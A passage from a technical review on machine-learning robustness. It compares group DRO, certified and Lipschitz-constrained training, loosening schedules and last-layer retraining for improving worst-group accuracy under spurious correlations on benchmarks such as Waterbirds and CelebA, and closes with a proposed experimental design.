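They conclude that group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping, which raises worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This fits CelebA, where group DRO gained nothing under standard settings, but on Waterbirds it was already 17 points ahead of ERM. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, early stopping helped group DRO reach 77.7% worst-group accuracy, against 66.0% for ERM, but a stronger penalty did not help.

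With early stopping on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 100% to 74.2% in training but rose from 76.9% to 86.0% in testing, the clearest case of the two accuracies moving in opposite directions. Early stopping severely reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy, probably because the network fits minority examples late. This is consistent with a simplified model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), in which margin growth always slows for majority examples but can speed up for minority examples.

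Even with a strong penalty, models generalise worse on small groups. With group DRO on Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ a constant, so that training gives more weight to small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

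Discarding majority examples also reduces memorisation, even in a model that fits its training set perfectly, because it changes how many examples the model must memorise if it relies on a given feature. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA data, with all groups the same size. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrowest network trained on all the data.

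### Whether a robustness constraint prevents memorising

Neither weight decay nor early stopping gives a robustness certificate. But in the linear example, the $\ell_2$ penalty is equivalent to training on noisy inputs, as one does for randomized smoothing. The weighted case with $\lambda=100$ corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A uniform constraint could therefore raise minority test accuracy if the loss is weighted by group.

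At the usual radii, deep networks seem able to memorise despite such constraints. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all its training images but far fewer test images, and Béthune and colleagues fitted random labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If images with different labels are far enough apart, a network can memorise each exception together with the ball around it. The benefit is more likely at radii large enough to make such exceptions hard to fit, but the loose bounds and lost detail discussed earlier also do more harm at those radii.

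### Later findings on model size

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger networks trained with ERM did not have lower worst-group accuracy, as would be expected if memorisation were the main problem. Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones did no better or worse than smaller ones.

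These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Sagawa and colleagues found the harm in 2020 when they weighted the groups equally. Under ERM, small networks also do poorly on the minority, so they have no advantage over larger ones. Larger pretrained networks may also start with better features for recognising birds, which would make the core feature less noisy and leave fewer examples to memorise.

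The results of LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, are harder to reconcile with a simple rule against large networks. They balanced the classes, not the groups, and fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with size by up to 12 points among networks that fit the training set perfectly and by up to 40 points among those that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising well past the size at which training accuracy reached 100%.

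The choice of class-balancing method strongly affected worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, sampling the smaller class more often or giving it more weight worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training runs. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfitted the few blond men because it was trained on the same images repeatedly. Removing examples from the larger class until the classes were equal in size avoided this collapse on CelebA, but it hurt worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it left only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

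In contrast to Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves that overparameterisation always improves minority performance in a random-feature model. In the paper's setting, the relation between input and outcome differs between the majority and the minority, so a model needs extra capacity to represent both. In Waterbirds, one rule based on the bird is right for every group, but the network may fail to learn it.

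Training with a larger learning rate can also reduce a network's reliance on spurious features. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that this effect was at least as strong as that of $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ penalties. Most of their networks reached 100% training accuracy without an explicit penalty, so a perfect fit does not force a network to rely on the spurious feature.

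Their explanation is that large steps make the scores grow quickly while the network still follows the spurious feature. Suppose 5% of examples are in the minority and the network gives every example a score of size 2, with the wrong sign for the minority. The minority then contributes 47% of the cross-entropy loss. If the scores triple, it contributes 99%, and the updates mostly reduce the network's reliance on the spurious feature. A strict Lipschitz bound might weaken this correction because it limits how much the scores can grow.

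### The parameters that a robust fit requires

Shrinking the network is a risky way to prevent memorisation if the network must also be robust. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, study the average distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ almost perfectly, they prove that, apart from a term that is small in high dimensions,

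$$S\le C\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the data and on how closely the classifier fits them. With about as many parameters as examples, the average distance must be small. Keeping it large takes on the order of $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the average distance indeed grew with the width of the network.

For Waterbirds at 224 by 224 pixels, $nd$ is about 720 million, roughly thirty times the number of parameters in a ResNet-50. This figure is not a usable threshold, because $C$ is unknown and photographs may vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways. The theorem also assumes that the data are concentrated in a particular sense and that even the best available classifier makes some errors on new data.

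So a small network has less capacity to memorise, but it cannot fit all the training data with large margins. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because von Berg and colleagues' bound applies only to classifiers that fit the training data more closely than even the best classifier would fit new data. It does not apply to a network that misclassifies some difficult training examples. A network can also have many parameters and low sensitivity, like the strongly penalised ResNet-50 trained with group DRO.

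A large average distance from the boundary does not protect the minority either. If 95% of examples lie at distance 1 and the memorised 5% at distance 0.01, the average is still 0.95. Von Berg and colleagues also restrict their result to test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover a shift toward the minority groups.

### The worst perturbation inside the worst group

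Group weighting and robust training fit into one objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_g}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\right).$$

The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation of each example, and the outer maximum picks the group with the highest average loss after perturbation. The radius $\varepsilon_g$ may differ between groups. Replacing the inner maximum with a guaranteed upper bound, such as the one from IBP, gives certified training weighted by group.

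Weighting removes the incentive to give up a small group. In the four-point example with a Lipschitz constant of 1, minimising the average loss at the default temperature gave up every minority example. Minimising the worst group's loss instead gives both the majority and the minority a score of 1, which is the core rule. Weighting can also counteract the pull toward features that are hard to perturb. When all four groups count equally, the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label, so it cannot help predict the error left by a penalty on the core weight.

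The distance between classes remains a limit under group weighting. In the same example, the core rule can reduce every group's perturbed loss to nearly zero at any radius below 1. Above 1, the balls around differently labelled examples overlap, so the worst group's cross-entropy loss is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, which a classifier attains by outputting a score of zero everywhere. Weighting no longer sacrifices the minority, but it may produce a classifier that does not distinguish the classes at all. At radius 1.5, a classifier that uses only the spurious coordinate can still reduce the average loss to 0.41.

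The combination can also fail to prevent memorisation. If a network reaches nearly zero perturbed loss on every training example, the group weights stop mattering, as they do with the ordinary loss.

### Two combined methods from 2025

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) use this objective but perturb the features in the network's last hidden layer instead of the pixels. They set $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, reasoning that a few examples may poorly represent the rest of their group. On Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is therefore about eight times the radius for landbirds on land. They approximate the worst perturbation with one step of gradient ascent.

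They also built tests in which the minority group changes between training and testing. In shifted CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, while all of those in the test set wear them. In shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues |
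|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Shifted Waterbirds | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Shifted CelebA | 59.8% | 72.1% |

On the original datasets, the perturbations add little to group DRO. On shifted CelebA, they add 12 points, far more than the variation between runs, but lower average accuracy by about one point. Perturbing the features seems to help most when the training examples represent the minority group poorly.

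In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) perturb the inputs instead. They replace the fixed radius with a penalty on the size of the change and approximate the worst case with 100 steps of gradient ascent. They use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with six groups defined by income and race. The mix of education levels differs between the training and test sets.

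| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Perturbations without group weights | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Perturbations with group weights | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Training on perturbations lowered worst-group accuracy by about 5 points when used without group weights. With group weights, it raised worst-group accuracy by about 5 points over group DRO, but this gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 6.1 points. The groups differ in income as well as race, so much of the improvement over ERM may come from balancing the two labels rather than from removing a spurious feature.

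Neither method certifies individual inputs, because both rely on gradient ascent to find perturbations. In Jo and colleagues' method, the last layer is linear, so one can calculate exactly how far the hidden features may move before the prediction changes. To certify the image, one must divide this distance by a bound on the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers, and their training does nothing to keep that constant small.

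## Schedules that loosen the robustness constraint during training

Unlike masks and group weights, a loosening schedule with a uniform constraint does not require anyone to identify the spurious feature in the training data. Training starts under a strong robustness constraint, which is weakened later. The strong constraint is meant to keep the network from relying on an easy spurious feature at first, and the weaker one is meant to give it enough flexibility to then classify the minority groups correctly.

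No published experiment appears to have loosened a certified constraint during training and reported worst-group accuracy. The case for the idea therefore rests on related methods and on studies of the order in which networks learn features.

### The proposal as an algorithm

Let $\varepsilon_e$ be the radius used in epoch $e$, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. A simple loosening schedule has four steps:

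1. Train for a fixed number of epochs at a large radius $\varepsilon_0$.
2. After each further epoch, multiply the radius by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but never go below a floor: $\varepsilon_{e+1}=\max(\varepsilon_{\min},\ \gamma\,\varepsilon_e)$.
3. Continue training at the floor until the network stops improving.
4. Compute the certificates of the final network.

With $\varepsilon_0=2.5$, a floor of 0.8 and $\gamma=0.9$, the radius reaches the floor after 11 reductions.

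The schedule can also change the weight $\alpha$ of the robust loss in $(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{bound}}$, or an upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant. Raising $L$ loosens the constraint, so the schedule needs a maximum for $L$ rather than a minimum. Lowering $\varepsilon$ still trains the network for a certificate at the smaller radius, whereas lowering $\alpha$ keeps the target radius but reduces the penalty for missing it. Raising $L$ from 1 to 2 halves every certified radius unless the margins grow.

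### Certified training usually tightens

Certified training usually tightens the robustness constraint as training proceeds. Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained their text classifiers with IBP, raising the weight on the robust loss steadily from 0 to 0.8 over 40 epochs and then training for 20 more epochs on the full objective. Heo and colleagues likewise started their masked training at a radius of zero.

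Schedules loosen the robustness constraint mainly to keep training stable. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) reports that strong regularisation at the start can make training unstable, so it increases its constraint linearly over the first five epochs. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) leaves out its Lipschitz regulariser during a warm-up phase, in which the network's Lipschitz constant grows.

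A loosening schedule starts training under a tight constraint, which these methods avoid. It could fail because the network learns nothing useful under that initial constraint, regardless of the groups in the data. A practical version might need a short tightening phase before the loosening begins.

### An annealed Lipschitz bound

Some methods loosen a constraint during training, but for other purposes. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) sets a minimum for how much a generative model's output must change when its input changes, and multiplies this minimum by 0.85 whenever the model comes close to it. This mostly gave a better likelihood than a fixed minimum. But the constraint has the opposite effect to a robustness constraint, which makes a model less sensitive to its input.

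In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) loosen an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant as they fit the curve $y=e^x$, whose slope grows without limit. They start the bound at 2 and multiply it by 1.5 whenever the network's estimated constant comes within 0.05 of it. The bound must increase six times before the network can match a slope of 20, which the curve reaches at about $x=3$.

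Over 200 epochs, the bound of Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network kept rising, while the bound of a Sandwich network, which limits each layer separately, stopped rising partway. This is probably because the Sandwich network's bound is loose, and a network that never gets close to its bound never triggers the next increase. In another test, both networks had to fit a sudden jump under a bound of 50. The Sandwich network's actual Lipschitz constant reached only 16% of the bound, while that of Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network reached 99.9%.

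A schedule for deep image classifiers would face the same problem, because their Lipschitz bounds are often loose. It would have to relax the constraint after a fixed number of epochs or use some other signal. The experiment measured only how well the networks fit a curve and included no classes or groups.

### LiST, which loosens and then tightens

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's confidence as the signal. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a number $T$ chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. $T$ is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

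Dividing the scores by $T$ also divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$. After each epoch, LiST therefore computes $T_e$ on a tenth of the training data that it has set aside, and updates the bound:

$$L_{e+1}=\frac{L_e}{T_e}.$$

A bound of 10 rises to 12.5 if $T_e=0.8$ and falls to 8 if $T_e=1.25$. An untrained network is underconfident, so the bound rises quickly at first. Once the network has learned enough to be overconfident, the bound falls until $T_e$ is close to 1. Training then continues on all the data with the bound fixed.

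Chiron and colleagues compared LiST with fixed bounds on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies are for an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Lipschitz bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| Fixed at 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 13.5% |
| Fixed at 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
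| Fixed at 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% | 0.8% |

LiST ended at a bound of about 35 with almost the same clean accuracy as a bound fixed at 32, so changing the bound during training seems to have had little lasting effect on average accuracy. The starting value also mattered little, since runs that began from 0.01 to 10 ended within 3% of each other. The gain in certified accuracy is uncertain, because Chiron and colleagues also report a LiST network with a final bound of 34.66 and a certified accuracy of only 25.8%.

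They did not measure accuracy by group, and calibration is a poor indicator of accuracy on minority groups. Suppose a classifier uses only the spurious feature and is right on 95% of the held-out examples. If it makes every prediction with 95% confidence, a score of $\log 19$, or 2.94, it is perfectly calibrated. LiST would then compute $T=1$ and leave the bound unchanged, even though the classifier gets every minority example wrong.

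### What remains of the early radius

A certificate depends only on the final network. If training begins at a radius of 2.5 and ends at 0.8, the early phase can affect the certificates only by changing the final weights.

The four-point example shows this exactly. As before, $a$ and $b$ are the scores for the correct label on the majority and minority groups. The network has Lipschitz constant 1, so $a+b\le2$ and correct scores are also certified radii. The margin $m$ in the hinge loss serves as the radius.

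At $m=2.5$, the loss is lowest at $a=2.5$ and $b=-0.5$, where the network misclassifies every minority example. When $m$ drops to 0.8, the majority examples no longer contribute to the loss. Gradient steps then raise $b$, and the Lipschitz constraint lowers $a$ by the same amount, until $a=1.2$ and $b=0.8$. The final network classifies every group correctly and is certified at radius 0.8, but no longer at 2.5.

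Training at $m=0.8$ from the start also gives both groups a certified radius of 0.8, but sooner. If $a$ and $b$ start at zero and gradient descent acts on them directly, $b$ has to rise by only 0.8, compared with 1.3 after the loosening, when the constraint also cancels half of each step. The minority groups therefore need more than three times as many steps to reach a score of 0.8 as they would with no early phase.

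In this example the loss has no local minima that could trap training, so starting with a tighter constraint cannot lead to a better result. A loosening schedule can raise worst-group accuracy only if the early phase leads a deep network to a solution it would not otherwise find.

### Why the order of learning might matter

The best argument for such an effect comes from studies of which features a network learns first. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang et al., 2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs consist of patches. One patch contains the core feature with strength $\beta_c$, another contains the spurious feature with strength $\beta_s$, and the rest contain noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples.

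Let $x_t$ be the network's response to a feature after $t$ steps, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Up to small factors, the response grows as

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta A x_t^2.$$

The growth coefficient $A$ is at least $\beta_s^3(2\zeta-1)$ for the spurious feature and at most $\beta_c^3$ for the core feature. A feature's growth speeds up as the network learns it, so the feature with the larger coefficient grows rapidly while the other has barely changed. If $\zeta=0.95$ and the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, the spurious coefficient is at least 7.2 times the core coefficient. Deng and colleagues prove that the network then learns the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core feature in the first phase of training.

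This head start also slows the learning of the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show that once a network makes the best possible use of the spurious feature, the gradient toward the core feature is multiplied by $4\zeta(1-\zeta)$. At $\zeta=0.95$ this is 0.19, so the network learns the core feature about five times as slowly. In their experiments on artificial data, simpler spurious features and stronger correlations both caused the same delay.

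If an early constraint could keep the network from using the spurious feature, the network would learn the core feature without this delay. The benefit would be largest when data or training time is limited. With unlimited data, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at $\zeta=0.99$.

### How an early uniform constraint can suppress the core feature

However, a uniform constraint applies to the core feature as well as the spurious one. As a rough extension of Deng and colleagues' model, suppose that perturbations can reduce the strength of a feature by up to $\varepsilon$ during the early phase, and let $\beta_c=1$, $\beta_s=2$ and $\zeta=0.95$. Under a uniform constraint, the growth coefficients become $0.9\,(2-\varepsilon)^3$ for the spurious feature and $(1-\varepsilon)^3$ for the core feature. A masked constraint on the spurious feature changes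 only the spurious coefficient. The table gives the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the core coefficient.

| Early radius $\varepsilon$ | Uniform constraint | Masked constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | About 1,200 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | Core feature does not grow | 0.46 |

The uniform constraint increases the spurious feature's head start because the same perturbation removes a larger share of the weaker core feature. At a radius of 1.2, the network could learn only the spurious feature until the radius fell below 1. With a masked constraint of the same radius, the core feature grows about twice as fast as the spurious one, as intended.

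The result would reverse if the core feature were the stronger one. But the network would then learn the core feature first anyway, so the schedule would be unnecessary.

A tight Lipschitz bound causes a similar problem, because with cross-entropy loss a bound of $L$ has the same effect as a temperature of $\tau=L$ in a network with Lipschitz constant 1. In the four-point example, raising the bound from 1 to 5 would help the minority groups as raising the temperature does, but only because it would end a phase that favoured the spurious feature.

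Deep networks may behave differently from these small models, but the small models' results are consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that image networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks rely more on backgrounds. A loosening schedule is therefore more likely to work if the constraint is masked in the early phase, though the schedule then still requires masks.

### What happens after the release

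Even if the network learns the core feature and ignores the spurious one during the early phase, it may begin to use the spurious feature once the constraint loosens, because that feature still predicts the label in most training examples.

A formula from Qiu and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how far this would go. Let the core feature contribute a score of $\gamma_c$ toward the correct label, and let the spurious feature contribute $\gamma_s$ toward the label it points to. The majority groups then have a score of $\gamma_c+\gamma_s$ and the minority groups $\gamma_c-\gamma_s$. With $\phi(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average loss is

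$$-\zeta\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\zeta)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

The table shows what this implies at $\zeta=0.95$ if the core score stays fixed after the release. The second column gives the gradient toward the spurious feature just after the release, relative to its value in a network that has learned nothing.

| Core score at release | Relative gradient toward spurious feature | Spurious score with the lowest loss | Resulting minority score |
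|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| 1 | 54% | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 24% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 1.49 | 3.51 |

If the schedule releases the constraint when the core score is only 1, the spurious feature eventually outweighs the core feature and the network misclassifies the minority examples. If the core score has reached 5, the gradient still favors using the spurious feature, but it is about 75 times weaker than at the start, and the minority examples stay correctly classified. The crossover is at a core score of about 1.8. The release should therefore wait until the network is confident about the core feature. A strong uniform constraint makes this hard to achieve because it limits the scores.

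The spurious score never returns to zero. As the core score grows without limit, Qiu and colleagues' formula gives the spurious score a limit of $\tfrac12\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}$, or 1.47 here, although they write that it returns to zero. The nonzero limit agrees with their experiments, in which networks kept the spurious feature long after learning the core feature. The networks gradually forgot the spurious feature only when the correlation was weak, at about $\zeta=0.6$.

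It is also difficult to choose when to loosen the constraint, because there may be no separate early phase. When Qiu and colleagues tested features made of a hierarchy of simpler parts, their networks learned the core and spurious features at the same time. Methods that identify minority examples by a partly trained network's mistakes then failed. Those methods, like a loosening schedule, assume that the network learns the spurious feature first. This assumption holds better for Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are much easier to learn than the birds.

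### Retraining the last layer

The proposal also assumes that early reliance on the spurious feature keeps the network from learning the core feature well, which is mostly untrue on the standard benchmarks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and got 73.8% worst-group accuracy. The same network reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey. The ERM network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

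The remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, using held-out data in which all groups are the same size. This means fitting a logistic regression to the network's internal features, with a penalty that can remove irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared the features that different training methods produce by retraining the last layer of each network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ERM. After retraining, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM. Group DRO had mainly changed how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves.

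Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks did not need strong regularisation to learn good features, and that those with higher accuracy on ordinary test data usually had better worst-group accuracy after retraining. If this pattern extends to robust training, an early constraint that lowers clean accuracy could leave the network with worse core features. Izmailov and colleagues mostly used networks pretrained on large datasets, which may have taught the networks to recognise birds and faces before they were trained on data with spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results on pairs of small images using networks that were not pretrained, except when the spurious feature agreed with every label and the core feature was much harder to learn.

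Last-layer retraining can also be combined with a certificate. The certified radius is the distance from the features to the last layer's decision boundary, divided by a Lipschitz bound on the earlier layers, and retraining changes only the distance. In the four-point example, suppose the features are the two coordinates and the old last layer uses only the spurious one. That layer has a radius of 3 at every point but mislabels the minority groups. Retraining on balanced data moves all the weight to the core coordinate, which gives every group correct labels with a radius of 1. Neither study computed certificates. A constrained network may also have lost details of the core feature that retraining cannot restore.

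### Starting with balanced data

Deng and colleagues' own method, progressive data expansion, resembles a loosening schedule, but it loosens a restriction on the training data. It starts by cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all. After a warm-up on this balanced set, it adds the remaining data a few examples at a time.

In the balanced set, $\zeta=0.5$, so the gradients toward the spurious feature from the majority and minority groups cancel out, while the core feature still grows unhindered. A uniform robustness constraint does not selectively suppress the spurious feature in this way, but data expansion needs group labels for the training set.

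The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Deng and colleagues report. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, grouped by toxicity and by the identities they mention.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.7% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
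| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the balanced data. Adding the rest of the data raised worst-group accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points over its level at the end of the warm-up. The advantage over group DRO on Waterbirds may reflect tuning, since group DRO reached 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' own experiments. But data expansion was much faster, needing about 9 epochs compared with 92 for group DRO.

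These experiments also provide the closest evidence on whether to release a restriction suddenly or gradually. On artificial data where 98% of examples belonged to the majority, adding all the remaining data at once after the warm-up gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.2%, while adding it gradually gave 93.0%. Suddenly releasing a robustness constraint might be similarly harmful.

On Waterbirds, accuracy also fell quickly when Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser's momentum, its running average of past gradients, after the warm-up. They conclude that the momentum preserves the direction learned from balanced data. This can be only part of the explanation, because with a typical coefficient of 0.9, less than 0.01% of a gradient's contribution remains after 100 steps. On the artificial data, moreover, the reset lowered worst-group accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Still, the Waterbirds result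 shows that a network can start using the spurious feature soon after a successful warm-up.

### A direct test

To test whether loosening helps, one could train the same network under different schedules that all end at the same radius $r$. The final phase should be equally long in every schedule, so that each network has the same amount of time to adapt to that radius.

| Arm | Constraint before the final phase | What the comparison tests |
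|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Radius $r$ throughout | Whether any schedule helps |
| Tightening | Radius rises from 0 to $r$ | The usual practice |
| Loosening | Radius falls from $4r$ to $r$ | The proposal |
| Shuffled | The radii of the loosening arm in random order | Whether the order matters or only the amount |
| Masked loosening | Large radius on the spurious feature only, then uniform radius $r$ | Whether the early constraint must be selective |
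| Fixed with retraining | Radius $r$ throughout, then a new last layer from balanced data | Whether a simpler method does as well |

The shuffled arm is important because a stronger average constraint could change worst-group accuracy even if the order of the radii made no difference. The learning rate can also change worst-group accuracy, which ranged from 85.4% to 90.3% in Deng and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments when only the learning rate after the warm-up varied. If the rate decays during training, a network in the loosening arm takes its largest steps under the strongest constraint and has little chance to change afterwards. Each arm should therefore use the same learning rates, and a second set of runs should keep the rate constant.

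The experiment should include Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core feature, and a dataset where the two are about equally hard to learn. Certified training of large networks is difficult, so a small dataset such as Decoy-MNIST is a sensible place to start. Every arm should get the same number of tuning attempts, judged by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

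The results should report each group's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at $r$ and several other radii. Measuring both at the end of the early phase and after the constraint is released would show whether the network had ignored the spurious feature and then returned to it. Retraining a copy of the last layer on balanced data at both points would show whether the constraint had removed the core feature or only reduced its weight.

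Worst-group accuracy is noisy, so comparisons need enough runs. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM networks had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points between runs on Waterbirds. If certified training varies as much, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires about eleven random seeds per arm. With the three seeds common in this field, such a difference would usually go undetected.

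Loosening would pass the test if it gave higher worst-group clean accuracy than both the fixed and the shuffled arms, without lowering certified accuracy at $r$ in any group. If it beat only the fixed arm, the benefit would come from the stronger average constraint. If it beat both arms but not last-layer retraining, its remaining advantage would be needing no balanced data for training.
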